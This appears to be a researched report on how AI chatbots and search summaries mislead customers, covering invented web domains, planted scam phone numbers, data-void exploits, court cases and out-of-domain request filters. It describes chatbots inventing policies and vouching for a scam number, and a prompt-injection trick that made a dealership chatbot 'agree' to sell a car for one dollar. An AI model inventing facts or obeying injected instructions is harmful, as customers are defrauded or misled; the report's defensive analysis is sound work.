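The researchers built an automated system that read about the products and websites of 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about them. It sent the prompts to two small, cheap models from 2025 at three temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At the lowest setting, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at the highest, its answers vary a great deal. The system then checked where each address in the answers led.

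The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, and 37% of them didn't work. About half of these dead addresses were non-existent pages on real websites, which an outsider can't exploit because the brand owns the site. An attacker needs an address whose main domain is still available to register. Unit 42 counted about 250,000 such domains, or roughly 270 per brand.

That total of 250,000 different domains is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's classification of only 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,600, as having an invented main domain. Some addresses in its other categories must also have had unregistered domains, so the total is best treated as approximate.

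The 37% also overstates what ordinary customers would see. The prompts deliberately exploited the models' tendency to accept a false premise, for instance by asking for the address of an administrative dashboard that might not exist. Unit 42 also left out replies in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know.

### Repetition as a measure of value

Unit 42 ranked the invented domains by how useful they would be to an attacker, using two kinds of repetition. One was whether a domain appeared at several temperatures. A domain that appears even at the lowest temperature is close to the model's standard answer, so many customers who ask a similar question are likely to receive it. The share of dead addresses was 43% at the highest temperature, 33% at the middle one and 35% at the lowest, so lowering the temperature doesn't remove such errors.

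The other measure was whether both models gave the same domain for the same prompt. An attacker can use a shared domain against users of several chatbots, and it may keep working after an operator changes models. Shared names are a minority, at least among software packages. On average, two of Churilov's models shared only 22% of their combined invented names. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that stable errors tend to be specific to one model.

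Both measures are plausible, but Unit 42 didn't test whether criminals registered the highly ranked domains more often than the others.

### Did criminals ask a model?

Unit 42 monitored the invented domains and found that criminals had registered several of them 18 to 51 days after its models produced them. It described six cases in detail.

| Target of the fake site | When the domain was registered |
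|---|---|
| A national postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the prediction |
| A national postal service, through a fake Android app | 51 days after |
| A sports betting company | 45 days after |
| A competing betting company | 40 days after |
| A regional European bank | 35 days after (a re-registration) |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before |

In the marketplace case, the models produced 13 addresses on one invented domain on 8 March 2026, some of them at the lowest temperature. On 31 March, somebody registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details, identity numbers and one-time passcodes. Files left on the server showed that the criminal had written the software with an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 concludes that the criminal also got the domain name from a model's predictions. But the report describes the criminal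 only copying the real shop and writing code, not asking for a domain name.

A criminal could have thought of the name without a language model. Fraudsters have long combined a brand with words such as "login" or "business", and language models have learned the same habits from human writing. In the clearest example, the bank in the United Arab Emirates, a criminal registered the domain on 1 April 2025, before one of the two models was released and 11 months before Unit 42's system produced the name. Unit 42 treats the case as confirmation of its theory, but it is equally good evidence that criminals think of these names on their own.

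With about 250,000 domains on the list, a few matches could also be coincidence. A fair test would compare how often criminals registered these domains with how often they registered equally plausible names that the models had not produced. Unit 42 reports no such comparison. Palo Alto Networks also has a reason to present the threat as serious, because it sells products that block malicious addresses.

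A chatbot that invents the address of an existing fraudulent site sends customers there regardless of how the criminal chose the name. Known malicious sites already made up 0.6% of the addresses in Unit 42's study (13,229 in total). However, Unit 42 didn't document anyone who reached a fraudulent site through a chatbot. Its study shows that models invent names that criminals also use, but not that criminals search for these invented names or that customers have lost money through them.

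### Watchlists and approved addresses

Security software usually blocks a website because somebody has reported it or it has a bad record. A newly registered domain has no record, so it can get past these checks for its first hours or days. Unit 42 proposes that defenders keep a watchlist of the domains that models invent for a brand, monitor new registrations and examine any site that appears on a listed domain. In the marketplace case, this method detected the registration on the day it happened.

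A brand could also register the most frequently invented domains itself. If each cost $10 a year, an average brand would pay about $2,700 a year for all 270 or so. But new models and questions would keep producing more, so it makes sense to buy only the ones that recur.

A simpler option for an airline's own chatbot is to compare every web address in a reply with a list of sites the airline has approved, and remove any that aren't on it before showing the reply. Unlike checking that the site exists, this works even if a criminal has already registered the invented address. It doesn't protect customers who ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT the same question.

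Web search doesn't fully solve the problem either. As long as nobody has registered an invented name, a chatbot that searches for it finds nothing and may notice the mistake. Once a criminal has built a site under that name, the search finds the site and the name appears to be real.

### Phone numbers that models make up

A language model can also make up a phone number, but a criminal will find it harder to exploit than an invented web address. Anyone can register an unclaimed domain in minutes, but a particular phone number may already belong to someone else or be unavailable.

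A chatbot can help a fraudster by falsely confirming that a phone number is genuine. Willison (2024) discusses a man who found a suspicious number while searching for Facebook's customer support. He asked Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook's messaging app, whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was and added that Meta listed it as a support contact, but the number belonged to a scammer. The model invented only the confirmation, on a subject that customers would expect the company's chatbot to know.

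### Planted numbers

Scammers more often plant their own phone numbers where a chatbot's web search will find them. They post a number on review sites, forums and other pages, next to an airline's name and words a customer might type. If the chatbot retrieves one of these pages, it may present the number as the airline's own.

*Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes the clearest documented case. Alex Rivlin wanted to book a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship. He called a number that he said was highlighted by Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The person who answered knew the shuttle prices and pickup points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day, two fraudulent charges appeared on his card, which were later reversed. The newspaper found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number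 for Disney and Princess cruises.

Later reports suggest that the practice is widespread in travel:

- CYJAX, a security company, found more than 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa, each with a phone number.
- Aurascape, another security company, reported in December 2025 that scammers had planted airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, blogs, YouTube and Yelp. In its tests, the AI search engine Perplexity gave a scam number for Emirates.
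- Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a monitoring system that had detected campaigns against 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel sites and banks.

These figures count attempts and don't measure how often chatbots repeat the phone numbers or how many people call them. Security companies also benefit from publicity about such threats.

It can also be unclear whether an AI feature supplied the scam number in a particular case. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes Marcia Hannon, who needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six elderly travellers. The phone number on their tickets didn't work, and after an hour in the airline's chat queue she still had 47 people ahead of her. She called a number that Google displayed, and the man who answered had her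 authorise a $4,500 charge, which American Express caught. Couch-Friedman reports that Google's AI features have shown scam numbers, but doesn't specify whether Hannon's came from one of them or from an ordinary search result.

### Data voids

Planted pages work best when they have little competition. Researchers call a search topic with few or no reliable sources a "data void". Because coverage is thin on the web itself, giving a chatbot web search doesn't fill the gap and may expose it to pages that attackers have planted there.

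Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how easily an attacker could exploit such gaps. They invented 56 harmless claims about which the web had little or no information, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always painted red, and published one web page for each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, producing 504 answers.

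The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with its content and a link. The result depended mainly on where the page was:

| Where the researchers put the page | Answers in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| On an established website, more than six years old | 56% |
| On a new website that they submitted to Google | 29% |
| On a new website that they left for search engines to find | 0% |

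This helps explain why scammers break into university and government websites. Aurascape also attributes the scammers' success partly to how they write their pages, using question-and-answer formats and often repeating the brand and number. Guerra and colleagues tested other writing features, including statistics, citations and an opening summary, and found no detectable effect. Only ten of their pages lacked these features, so they could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

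Asking sceptical questions gave users little protection. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among answers that used the page's content, 41% of those to sceptical questions included a warning or expressed doubt, compared with 16% of those to neutral ones. Overall, about 22% of the 504 answers repeated the false content without a warning.

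A fake airline phone number is harder to plant than an invented claim because the airline's own website competes with the planted pages, so the 31% figure can't be applied to phone scams. But there can be little official information on narrower questions, such as how to reach a person at the airline or book a shuttle in Venice. Google told The Washington Post that its AI Overviews work well for common searches and that it was still working on "rarer queries like these".

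*LLMs grooming or data voids*, an audit of political disinformation, found a similar pattern when it examined 416 answers from four chatbots in April 2025. Only 8% cited a network of Kremlin-linked websites, and nearly all of those were answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news hadn't covered.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots shopping questions about 151 brands. Risky websites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Smaller brands seemed to be the worst affected, and questions about a brand's regional websites caused more problems than most. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

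### How the AI companies have responded

The researchers reported the findings of the 374-brand study to Google and OpenAI. According to Globes, Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That variation makes the problem harder to confirm, but a scammer can still profit from a number that only some users see.

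One remedy is for the chatbot to decline to answer, as Perplexity did when Gizmodo asked it for the Emirates number after Aurascape's report. It said that many of the numbers online were unreliable and referred the user to the airline's website. Declining is safe but not very helpful. Two search specialists told The Washington Post that Google should take business numbers only from its databases of vetted information. An airline can easily do the same for its own chatbot by having the software insert its number from a fixed record.

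### What the cases confirm of Ye and Li's scenario

The phone scams confirm the harm Ye and Li expected. Travellers have given card details to criminals after an AI system answered a question badly, and the criminals didn't have to intercept any messages. The studies of packages and web addresses also confirm that an outsider can search for exploitable errors systematically and cheaply, as Churilov's whole test cost about $1,160.

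In no documented case did an attacker search systematically for a chatbot's weak topics and then use them to cause harm. Researchers carried out the systematic searches. The scammers who planted phone numbers didn't need to search, because they could pick any large airline, publish their number widely and wait. Their planted numbers made the chatbot's sources worse, whereas the criminals Ye and Li describe only exploit a weakness that already exists.

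The cases also mostly involve general assistants and search engines rather than a company's own customer service chatbot. ABC7 Chicago's *West suburban woman recovers nearly $4K after fake airline support scam* (2026) reports the closest match. An Icelandair customer said she got the scammer's number from a live chat she believed to be the airline's. Icelandair found no evidence that the number came from its systems. She also described the other party as a "guy on live chat", so it may have been a person. The Meta AI case involved a company's own chatbot, but the scammer had no part in producing the wrong answer.

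Invented addresses and packages also depend on stable errors, not on the unpredictable behaviour that Ye and Li warned about.

An airline's chatbot that answers only from the airline's own documents is largely safe from planted phone numbers, because a scammer can't add to them. If the airline connects the chatbot to web search to fill gaps in its coverage, it may retrieve the same planted pages that general assistants do.

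## What goes wrong in customer service

Most known cases of a company's own chatbot causing trouble involve no attacker. An honest customer may have asked about something the chatbot gets wrong, or a user may have misled it on purpose. In other cases, the operator had it handle subjects it wasn't capable of handling. Scammers who plant phone numbers mostly exploit general assistants and search engines rather than company chatbots.

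### Honest customers

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the airline didn't accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy.

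According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because Air Canada was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity when the chatbot was only part of its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers rejected this too, since customers have no reason to think one part of a company's site is more reliable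 than another.

Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that it made the statement negligently. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, one in the price paid and one in the bereavement price, so the award appears to be $20 too low.)

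Bereavement fares are within an airline chatbot's scope, so a filter for off-topic requests would have correctly let Moffatt's question through. Air Canada had the right answer on its website, so it could have found the chatbot's error by asking it about each published policy and comparing the replies with the pages.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the reply may have been fixed text that an employee wrote. If so, everyone who asked the same question would have received the same wrong answer.

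A language model can also invent a company policy. In April 2025, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, began logging some customers out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that each subscription covered only one device as a security measure. "Sam" was a chatbot, and Cursor had no such rule. Other customers read about the reply online and said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised on the forum Hacker News. He said that a change to login security had caused the logouts and that customers could use Cursor on several machines. The company refunded the customer and began labelling AI-written support emails.

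This question was also in scope. The support material probably didn't cover a fault that the company had only just introduced, so the chatbot should have passed the question to a person. Instead, it invented an explanation that angered customers by making an accident look like a deliberate restriction.

### Users who do it on purpose

In December 2023, technology entrepreneur Chris Bakke tried the ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California. He instructed it to agree with everything the customer said and to call every reply legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe SUV. The chatbot accepted, but Bakke didn't get the car. After he posted the exchange online, other people tried similar tricks and the dealership took the chatbot down.

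Bakke used prompt injection, so he didn't need to search for a weak topic. The chatbot had no power to sell a car, but nothing stopped it from writing as if it did. A court would probably not have enforced the deal, because a buyer generally can't hold a seller to an offer the buyer knows isn't serious.

A Chinese court has ruled on a more serious promise by an AI system. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked the system about a university, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When Liang presented evidence of the mistake, the system offered compensation if its answer proved wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone. The law firm Gowling WLG puts the promised sum at 100,000 yuan, but Liang sued for nearly 10,000.

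The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. The court held that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't make binding promises by itself, and that the developer hadn't authorised this one to make promises on the company's behalf. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, adds that the provider had warned users about errors and taken steps to reduce them, and that Liang had shown no actual harm. A claim by Bakke would have been even weaker, because he dictated the promise himself.

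The outcome could be different for a retailer that authorises its chatbot to quote prices or grant refunds. If the chatbot can also issue a voucher or send money to a card, a user may not need to go to court. The company would have to notice the mistake and recover the money.

Some users deliberately take a chatbot off topic just to get free computing. A retail assistant built on a general-purpose model may write code for them if its safeguards fail, as the simulated water-bottle seller did in Kaya and colleagues' work. The operator then pays for work unrelated to its business.

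These running costs are small unless somebody automates the requests. If each coding answer takes 2,000 tokens and the company pays $10 per million tokens, an answer costs two cents. A visitor who asks for 50 answers a day would cost the company $1 a day, and a program that sends 10,000 requests a day would cost it $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. Rate limits work better against this abuse than against a search for weak topics, because the abuser needs many answers and the searcher may need only one error.

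### A chatbot deployed beyond its coverage

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. They asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance. According to Quartz, the chatbot replied, "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." The city states on its website that refusing tenants because they receive rental assistance has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

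The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists other errors. The chatbot told users that businesses could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law forbids it. Another answer would have led employers to take an illegal share of workers' tips. The chatbot also couldn't give the correct minimum wage. All these questions were in scope, since the city built the chatbot to answer them.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city knew about the errors within days and kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. A spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers and that the site advised users to check its replies against the links provided. The city later strengthened its warnings and improved some answers. It also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept.

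In March 2025, New York City extended its chatbot from business rules to government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found in December that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently give accurate answers. The city had therefore created many weak topics by widening the chatbot's scope before fixing its coverage of the original subject.

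The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said in January 2026 that scrapping it could save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, and building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken it down by 4 February. A shopkeeper who refused cash on its advice could have broken the law, but no victim is known, and the documented harm is limited to wrong answers and wasted public money.

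### How the law stands in late 2026

Moffatt's case is still the best-known ruling on a customer service chatbot, but it came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts in other countries. In South Africa, for example, no reported case had tested corporate liability for chatbots by October 2026, according to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026). They expect courts there to reason much as the tribunal did.

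Several courts elsewhere dealt with false statements by AI systems in 2026. The Hamburg case in the table comes from the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

| Court | False or disputed statement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Internet Court, January | A general AI system promised to pay for its own errors | The provider is not liable |
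| A court in Hamburg, reported in March | The chatbot Grok wrote that an association received government money | The operator is liable |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamm, May | A clinic's chatbot described its directors as medical specialists | The clinic must stop such claims |
| Regional Court of Munich, May | Google's AI Overviews linked two publishers to scams | Interim injunction against Google |

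The Hamm case is the only one of the four about a company's own customer service chatbot. The company, Aesthetify, is a clinic that offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. Its two directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors, but neither has trained as a specialist. In April 2025, the chatbot answered three plainly worded questions about their qualifications. It called them specialists each time but gave three different titles, two of which don't exist. Every reply ended with an offer to book an appointment.

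The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its false answers were not the clinic's own conduct. It also said that the developer had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's material, and that this material contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. Even if that is true, a gap in the material can cause an error, because a language model may guess whether someone is a specialist when the documents never mention it.

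After the association complained, the clinic told the chatbot to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist. It also added a filter that removed the word from replies. Because the repair was easy, the judges concluded that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it. They held that the clinic should have foreseen such an obvious question and prevented the error before launch. They also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, finding that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans.

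DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) sees the Hamm and Moffatt decisions as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like fixed text on a website. But the Hamm judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The judges also left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions, as in the case of Bakke's one-dollar car.

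The Munich ruling attracted more attention when news of it broke in June, but it concerns search summaries, not customer service. The regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026) describes searches for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own search box had suggested. The AI-written summary began with "yes" and listed dishonest practices. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's AI had confused the publishers with other companies and that Google planned to appeal.

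The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, mainly because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users could check the links. The judges answered that a statement's publisher normally remains liable even if readers can disprove it, and that the summaries would be far less useful if people had to check every source. The same objection applies to New York's advice to verify the chatbot's replies.

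It is less clear whether the ruling would help a traveller who calls a scammer's number found in a search summary. A planted number does appear on the linked page, so Google could argue that the summary only repeated somebody else's claim.

The Chinese and German decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Liang wanted damages from the provider of a general AI system and had to show fault and harm. The German plaintiffs in Hamm and Munich mainly wanted the false statements to stop, which didn't require proving that the operator was at fault. A warning that the system may make mistakes can therefore help a company defend against a claim for damages but still not protect it from an injunction.

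Regulators may also intervene. In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for companies that use automated customer service in New York. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that companies would have to disclose that they use it, offer customers a person to talk to, and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that companies would have to transfer customers quickly if the chatbot couldn't fulfil a request. In effect, the rule would require abstention. It would also cover customers who lose time but not enough money to justify a lawsuit.

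### How often such failures occur

The publicised cases don't show how often chatbots are wrong, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well or how many errors went unreported. Suppose two airlines' chatbots each answer a million questions a year. The first gets 5% wrong, and one in 50,000 of its errors reaches a court or newspaper. The second gets 0.1% wrong, and one in 1,000 of its errors becomes public. Each airline has one public case a year, although the first chatbot makes 50 times as many mistakes.

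The tests in New York don't give an error rate either. Reporters look for questions on which a wrong answer matters, so the share of errors they find may be much higher than the share ordinary users see. The city cited thousands of accurate answers but didn't give the number of inaccurate ones. In the Hamm case, all three quoted answers were wrong, but they concerned the same fact.

Of the studies described earlier, Khairy and colleagues' random tests of meeting assistants came closest to measuring ordinary use, and they found failures in 2.9% of answers. But a customer service chatbot with different documents and tools could do much better or worse.

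An operator can estimate its chatbot's error rate by checking a random sample of real conversations. If 10 of 1,000 replies are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If none are wrong, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong answers in a million. A low average rate also offers little protection against someone who knows which questions the chatbot gets wrong.

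### What an attacker could gain

These cases show that a weak topic can be easy to find, although nobody in them was looking for one to make money. The reporters in New York needed only a public website and some knowledge of the law, and three questions were enough to reveal the weakness in the clinic's chatbot.

Making money from the operator is harder. An attacker copying Moffatt's claim would first have to buy full-price tickets, and Moffatt also supplied a death certificate. The claimant must have reasonably relied on the false answer, and an attacker who went looking for the error did not. The attacker could lie about this, but would be lying in a legal claim for a few hundred dollars. The company faces more risk if it settles small complaints without checking them, because one repeatable error could then support many claims.

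The risk also grows when the chatbot can pay refunds itself, because a wrong answer about the refund period could lead directly to a payment, without a complaint or a tribunal. The operator can prevent this by having the refund software check the dates and fare rules, whatever the chatbot has told the customer.

A competitor could exploit a chatbot's weak topic without committing fraud. German law lets competitors and consumer associations take action against misleading advertising. A competing clinic could question Aesthetify's chatbot about qualifications, prices and results, and sue over false replies. In the Hamm case, the clinic had to pay the costs of the lawsuit and only €260 in warning costs, but it could be fined up to €250,000 for each future violation.

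Customers could lose the most if a criminal uses a company's chatbot to confirm a lie. Meta's chatbot confirmed one by accident when it vouched for a scammer's phone number. A fraudster who discovered that a bank's chatbot reliably confirmed a fake offer could invite victims to check the offer with the chatbot themselves. This would closely fit Ye and Li's scenario.

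## Detecting out-of-domain requests before the chatbot answers

Ye and Li's main defence against out-of-domain attacks is a filter that checks each request before the chatbot answers it. They want the chatbot to monitor its own confidence, for instance with a detector that classifies requests as in-domain or out-of-domain. Such a filter scores each request and compares the score with a threshold. Requests that pass go to the chatbot, and the software refuses the others or hands them to a person.

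The simplest score is the highest probability that an intent classifier gives to any intent:

score(x) = max P(intent | x), and the filter accepts x if score(x) ≥ t

A filter that accepts a request when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold fails if the classifier is overconfident. In the earlier example, the airline's classifier took "rent me a car" for a flight booking with 94% confidence, so the request would pass a threshold of 90%. Better filters either use a classifier trained to be less confident about such requests or replace confidence with a different score.

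### Misses and false alarms

A filter can make two kinds of error. The missed share is the proportion of out-of-domain requests it lets through, and the false-alarm share is the proportion of in-domain requests it stops. Suppose an airline's chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 5% are out of domain, and its filter catches 90% of those with a false-alarm share of 5%. Each day the filter lets through 50 out-of-domain requests and stops 475 in-domain ones.

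| | Out of domain | In domain |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 500 | 9,500 |
| Stopped by the filter | 450 | 475 |
| Passed to the chatbot | 50 | 9,025 |

The filter stops more in-domain requests than out-of-domain ones, because in-domain requests are 19 times as common. If an employee spends five minutes on each stopped request, the airline pays for 77 hours of work a day, and just over half of that time goes to customers the chatbot could have served.

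A stricter threshold catches more out-of-domain requests but raises more false alarms. To compare filters, researchers often fix the detection rate at 95% and report the share of in-domain requests wrongly flagged (FPR95). At an FPR95 of 20%, the airline's filter would stop 1,900 genuine requests a day to catch 475 of the 500 out-of-domain ones. Some papers instead fix the share of in-domain requests accepted at 95% and report the share of out-of-domain requests missed. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, with out-of-domain requests as the positive cases.

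### The gap that CLINC150 exposed

The standard test for these filters is CLINC150, a dataset that Larson and colleagues built around 150 intents, with 100 training examples for each. It also has 1,200 unsupported requests, of which 100 are for training, 100 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

The best classifier, based on the language model BERT, chose the right intent for 96.9% of supported requests. But with "out of scope" added as a 151st intent, it recognised only 40.3% of unsupported requests. A confidence threshold raised this to 52.3%, and training the extra intent on 250 unsupported examples instead of 100 raised it to 59.2%. No system recognised more than 66% of unsupported requests. Google's commercial platform DialogFlow, trained with the extra intent, got 91.7% of supported requests right and missed 86% of the unsupported ones.

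More training examples help, but they are expensive, and Ye and Li regard this expense as the main research problem. Larson and colleagues used prompts meant to produce unsupported requests, but only about 69% of the requests they collected this way were unsupported. Someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

### Artificial out-of-domain requests

Ye and Li cite two possible solutions. In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) generate artificial out-of-domain requests to train a classifier. They aim to make these resemble real requests, because a classifier is most likely to misjudge requests with familiar phrasing. For example, a user may say "Turn on the Bluetooth please" to a phone without Bluetooth. The assistant was trained on many requests of the form "turn on ... please", so it may classify this one as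 in-domain with high confidence.

The classifier trains on real and artificial requests together and minimises

loss = average of −ln P(correct intent) on real requests − α × average entropy on artificial requests

where α sets the weight of the second term (1 in the experiments). Entropy is −Σ P(i) ln P(i), summed over the intents, and is highest when all intents are equally likely. The airline classifier's probabilities for "rent me a car" (93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%) have an entropy of 0.27, while three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. Training on similar artificial requests pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities, which would put the request far below a threshold of 90%.

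Three components work together to produce the artificial requests:

1. An autoencoder learns to turn a real request into a list of numbers, called a code, and to turn the code back into a sentence.
2. A generator makes fake codes from random numbers. A discriminator tries to tell them from real codes, and the generator learns to fool it, so the decoded sentences come to resemble real requests.
3. An auxiliary classifier tries to assign each decoded sentence to an intent. The generator also learns to make this classifier's probabilities as equal as possible, so that the sentence fits no intent.

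The results include "What meetings can I schedule there" and "Please obtain French". In an extended version, the autoencoder also learns from unlabelled requests, such as those in user logs, which contain some real out-of-domain requests.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. For Bixby, they treated 310 of its 1,310 intents as unsupported, so many out-of-domain requests looked like supported ones. They also collected chit-chat and nonsense from user logs. The table shows the share of out-of-domain requests the filter misses when it accepts 95% of in-domain requests, which appears to be how the paper uses FPR95.

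| Method | CLINC150 | Bixby look-alikes | Bixby chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest intent probability | 39.7% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| ODIN, an adjusted version of that score | 26.0% | 77.6% | 37.9% |
| Training on real requests with words randomly replaced | 34.0% | 77.9% | 19.2% |
| Training on generated requests | 25.0% | 76.2% | 7.7% |
| The same, with unlabelled requests | 23.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |

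The method works very well on chit-chat. On CLINC150, it is only slightly better than ODIN, and it still misses nearly three-quarters of the look-alikes. It doesn't reduce accuracy on supported CLINC150 requests, which was 93.3%, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary classifier.

The unlabelled requests help only indirectly. When the researchers used them as out-of-domain examples, AUROC on the look-alikes fell to 0.34, worse than guessing, probably because the classifier learned to reject the many genuine requests among them. The method also still needs some labelling. Zheng and colleagues trained without labelled out-of-domain requests but used 100 for validation on CLINC150 and 1,200 for Bixby.

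### Distance from the training data

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a method that redesigns the classifier so that its confidence falls as a request gets further from the training data.

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far a request lies from the boundary between two intents. "Rent me a car" can lie far on the "book a flight" side, and so be classified with high confidence, even if it is unlike any flight booking in the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, argues that a good measure of uncertainty should account for a request's distance from the training data as well as from the boundary.

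If nothing is known about out-of-domain requests, the safest prediction is a mixture:

P(intent | x) = q × P_in(intent | x) + (1 − q) × 1/K

Here q is the probability that the request is in-domain, P_in is the classifier's normal prediction, and K is the number of intents. If q is 10% for "rent me a car", the airline classifier's 94% confidence falls to 0.1 × 0.936 + 0.9 × 0.333, or about 39%.

To estimate q, even implicitly, the network needs a sense of distance, but an ordinary network may give very different sentences almost the same internal representation. SNGP therefore limits how far the network can distort distances. If d(x, x′) is the difference in meaning between two requests and h(x) is the network's representation of x, the method aims for

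L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

Each layer of the network adds a correction to its input. Spectral normalization scales down the layer's weights so that the correction changes any distance by at most a fraction α. After n layers, the lower bound L₁ is (1 − α)ⁿ and the upper bound L₂ is (1 + α)ⁿ. With 12 layers and an α of 0.1, every distance stays between 0.28 and 3.1 times its original size, so the network can't map two very different requests to the same point.

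SNGP also replaces the classifier's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. The similarity between a new request and training example i is kᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/2), where dᵢ is now the distance between their representations. The uncertainty is

u = 1 − kᵀVk

where k lists the similarities to all the training examples and V is a matrix computed from the training data. With a single training example and V equal to 1, u is 0 at distance 0, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. When u is large, the model averages its prediction over a wide range of possible scores, which brings the probabilities of the intents closer together. The exact calculation is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP uses an approximation.

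On CLINC150, SNGP raised BERT's AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969 without any out-of-domain training examples. Spectral normalization alone reached 0.922 and the Gaussian process alone 0.941, so both changes contribute. SNGP took 17 milliseconds per request, compared with 10 for ordinary BERT and 84 for an ensemble of ten BERT models. Zheng and colleagues used a simpler type of classifier, so the two papers' results don't show which approach is better.

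### Language models as detectors

Operators can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a request is in scope. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the CLINC150 intents and an "out of scope" option, but no training examples. It caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT that they had trained on the full dataset.

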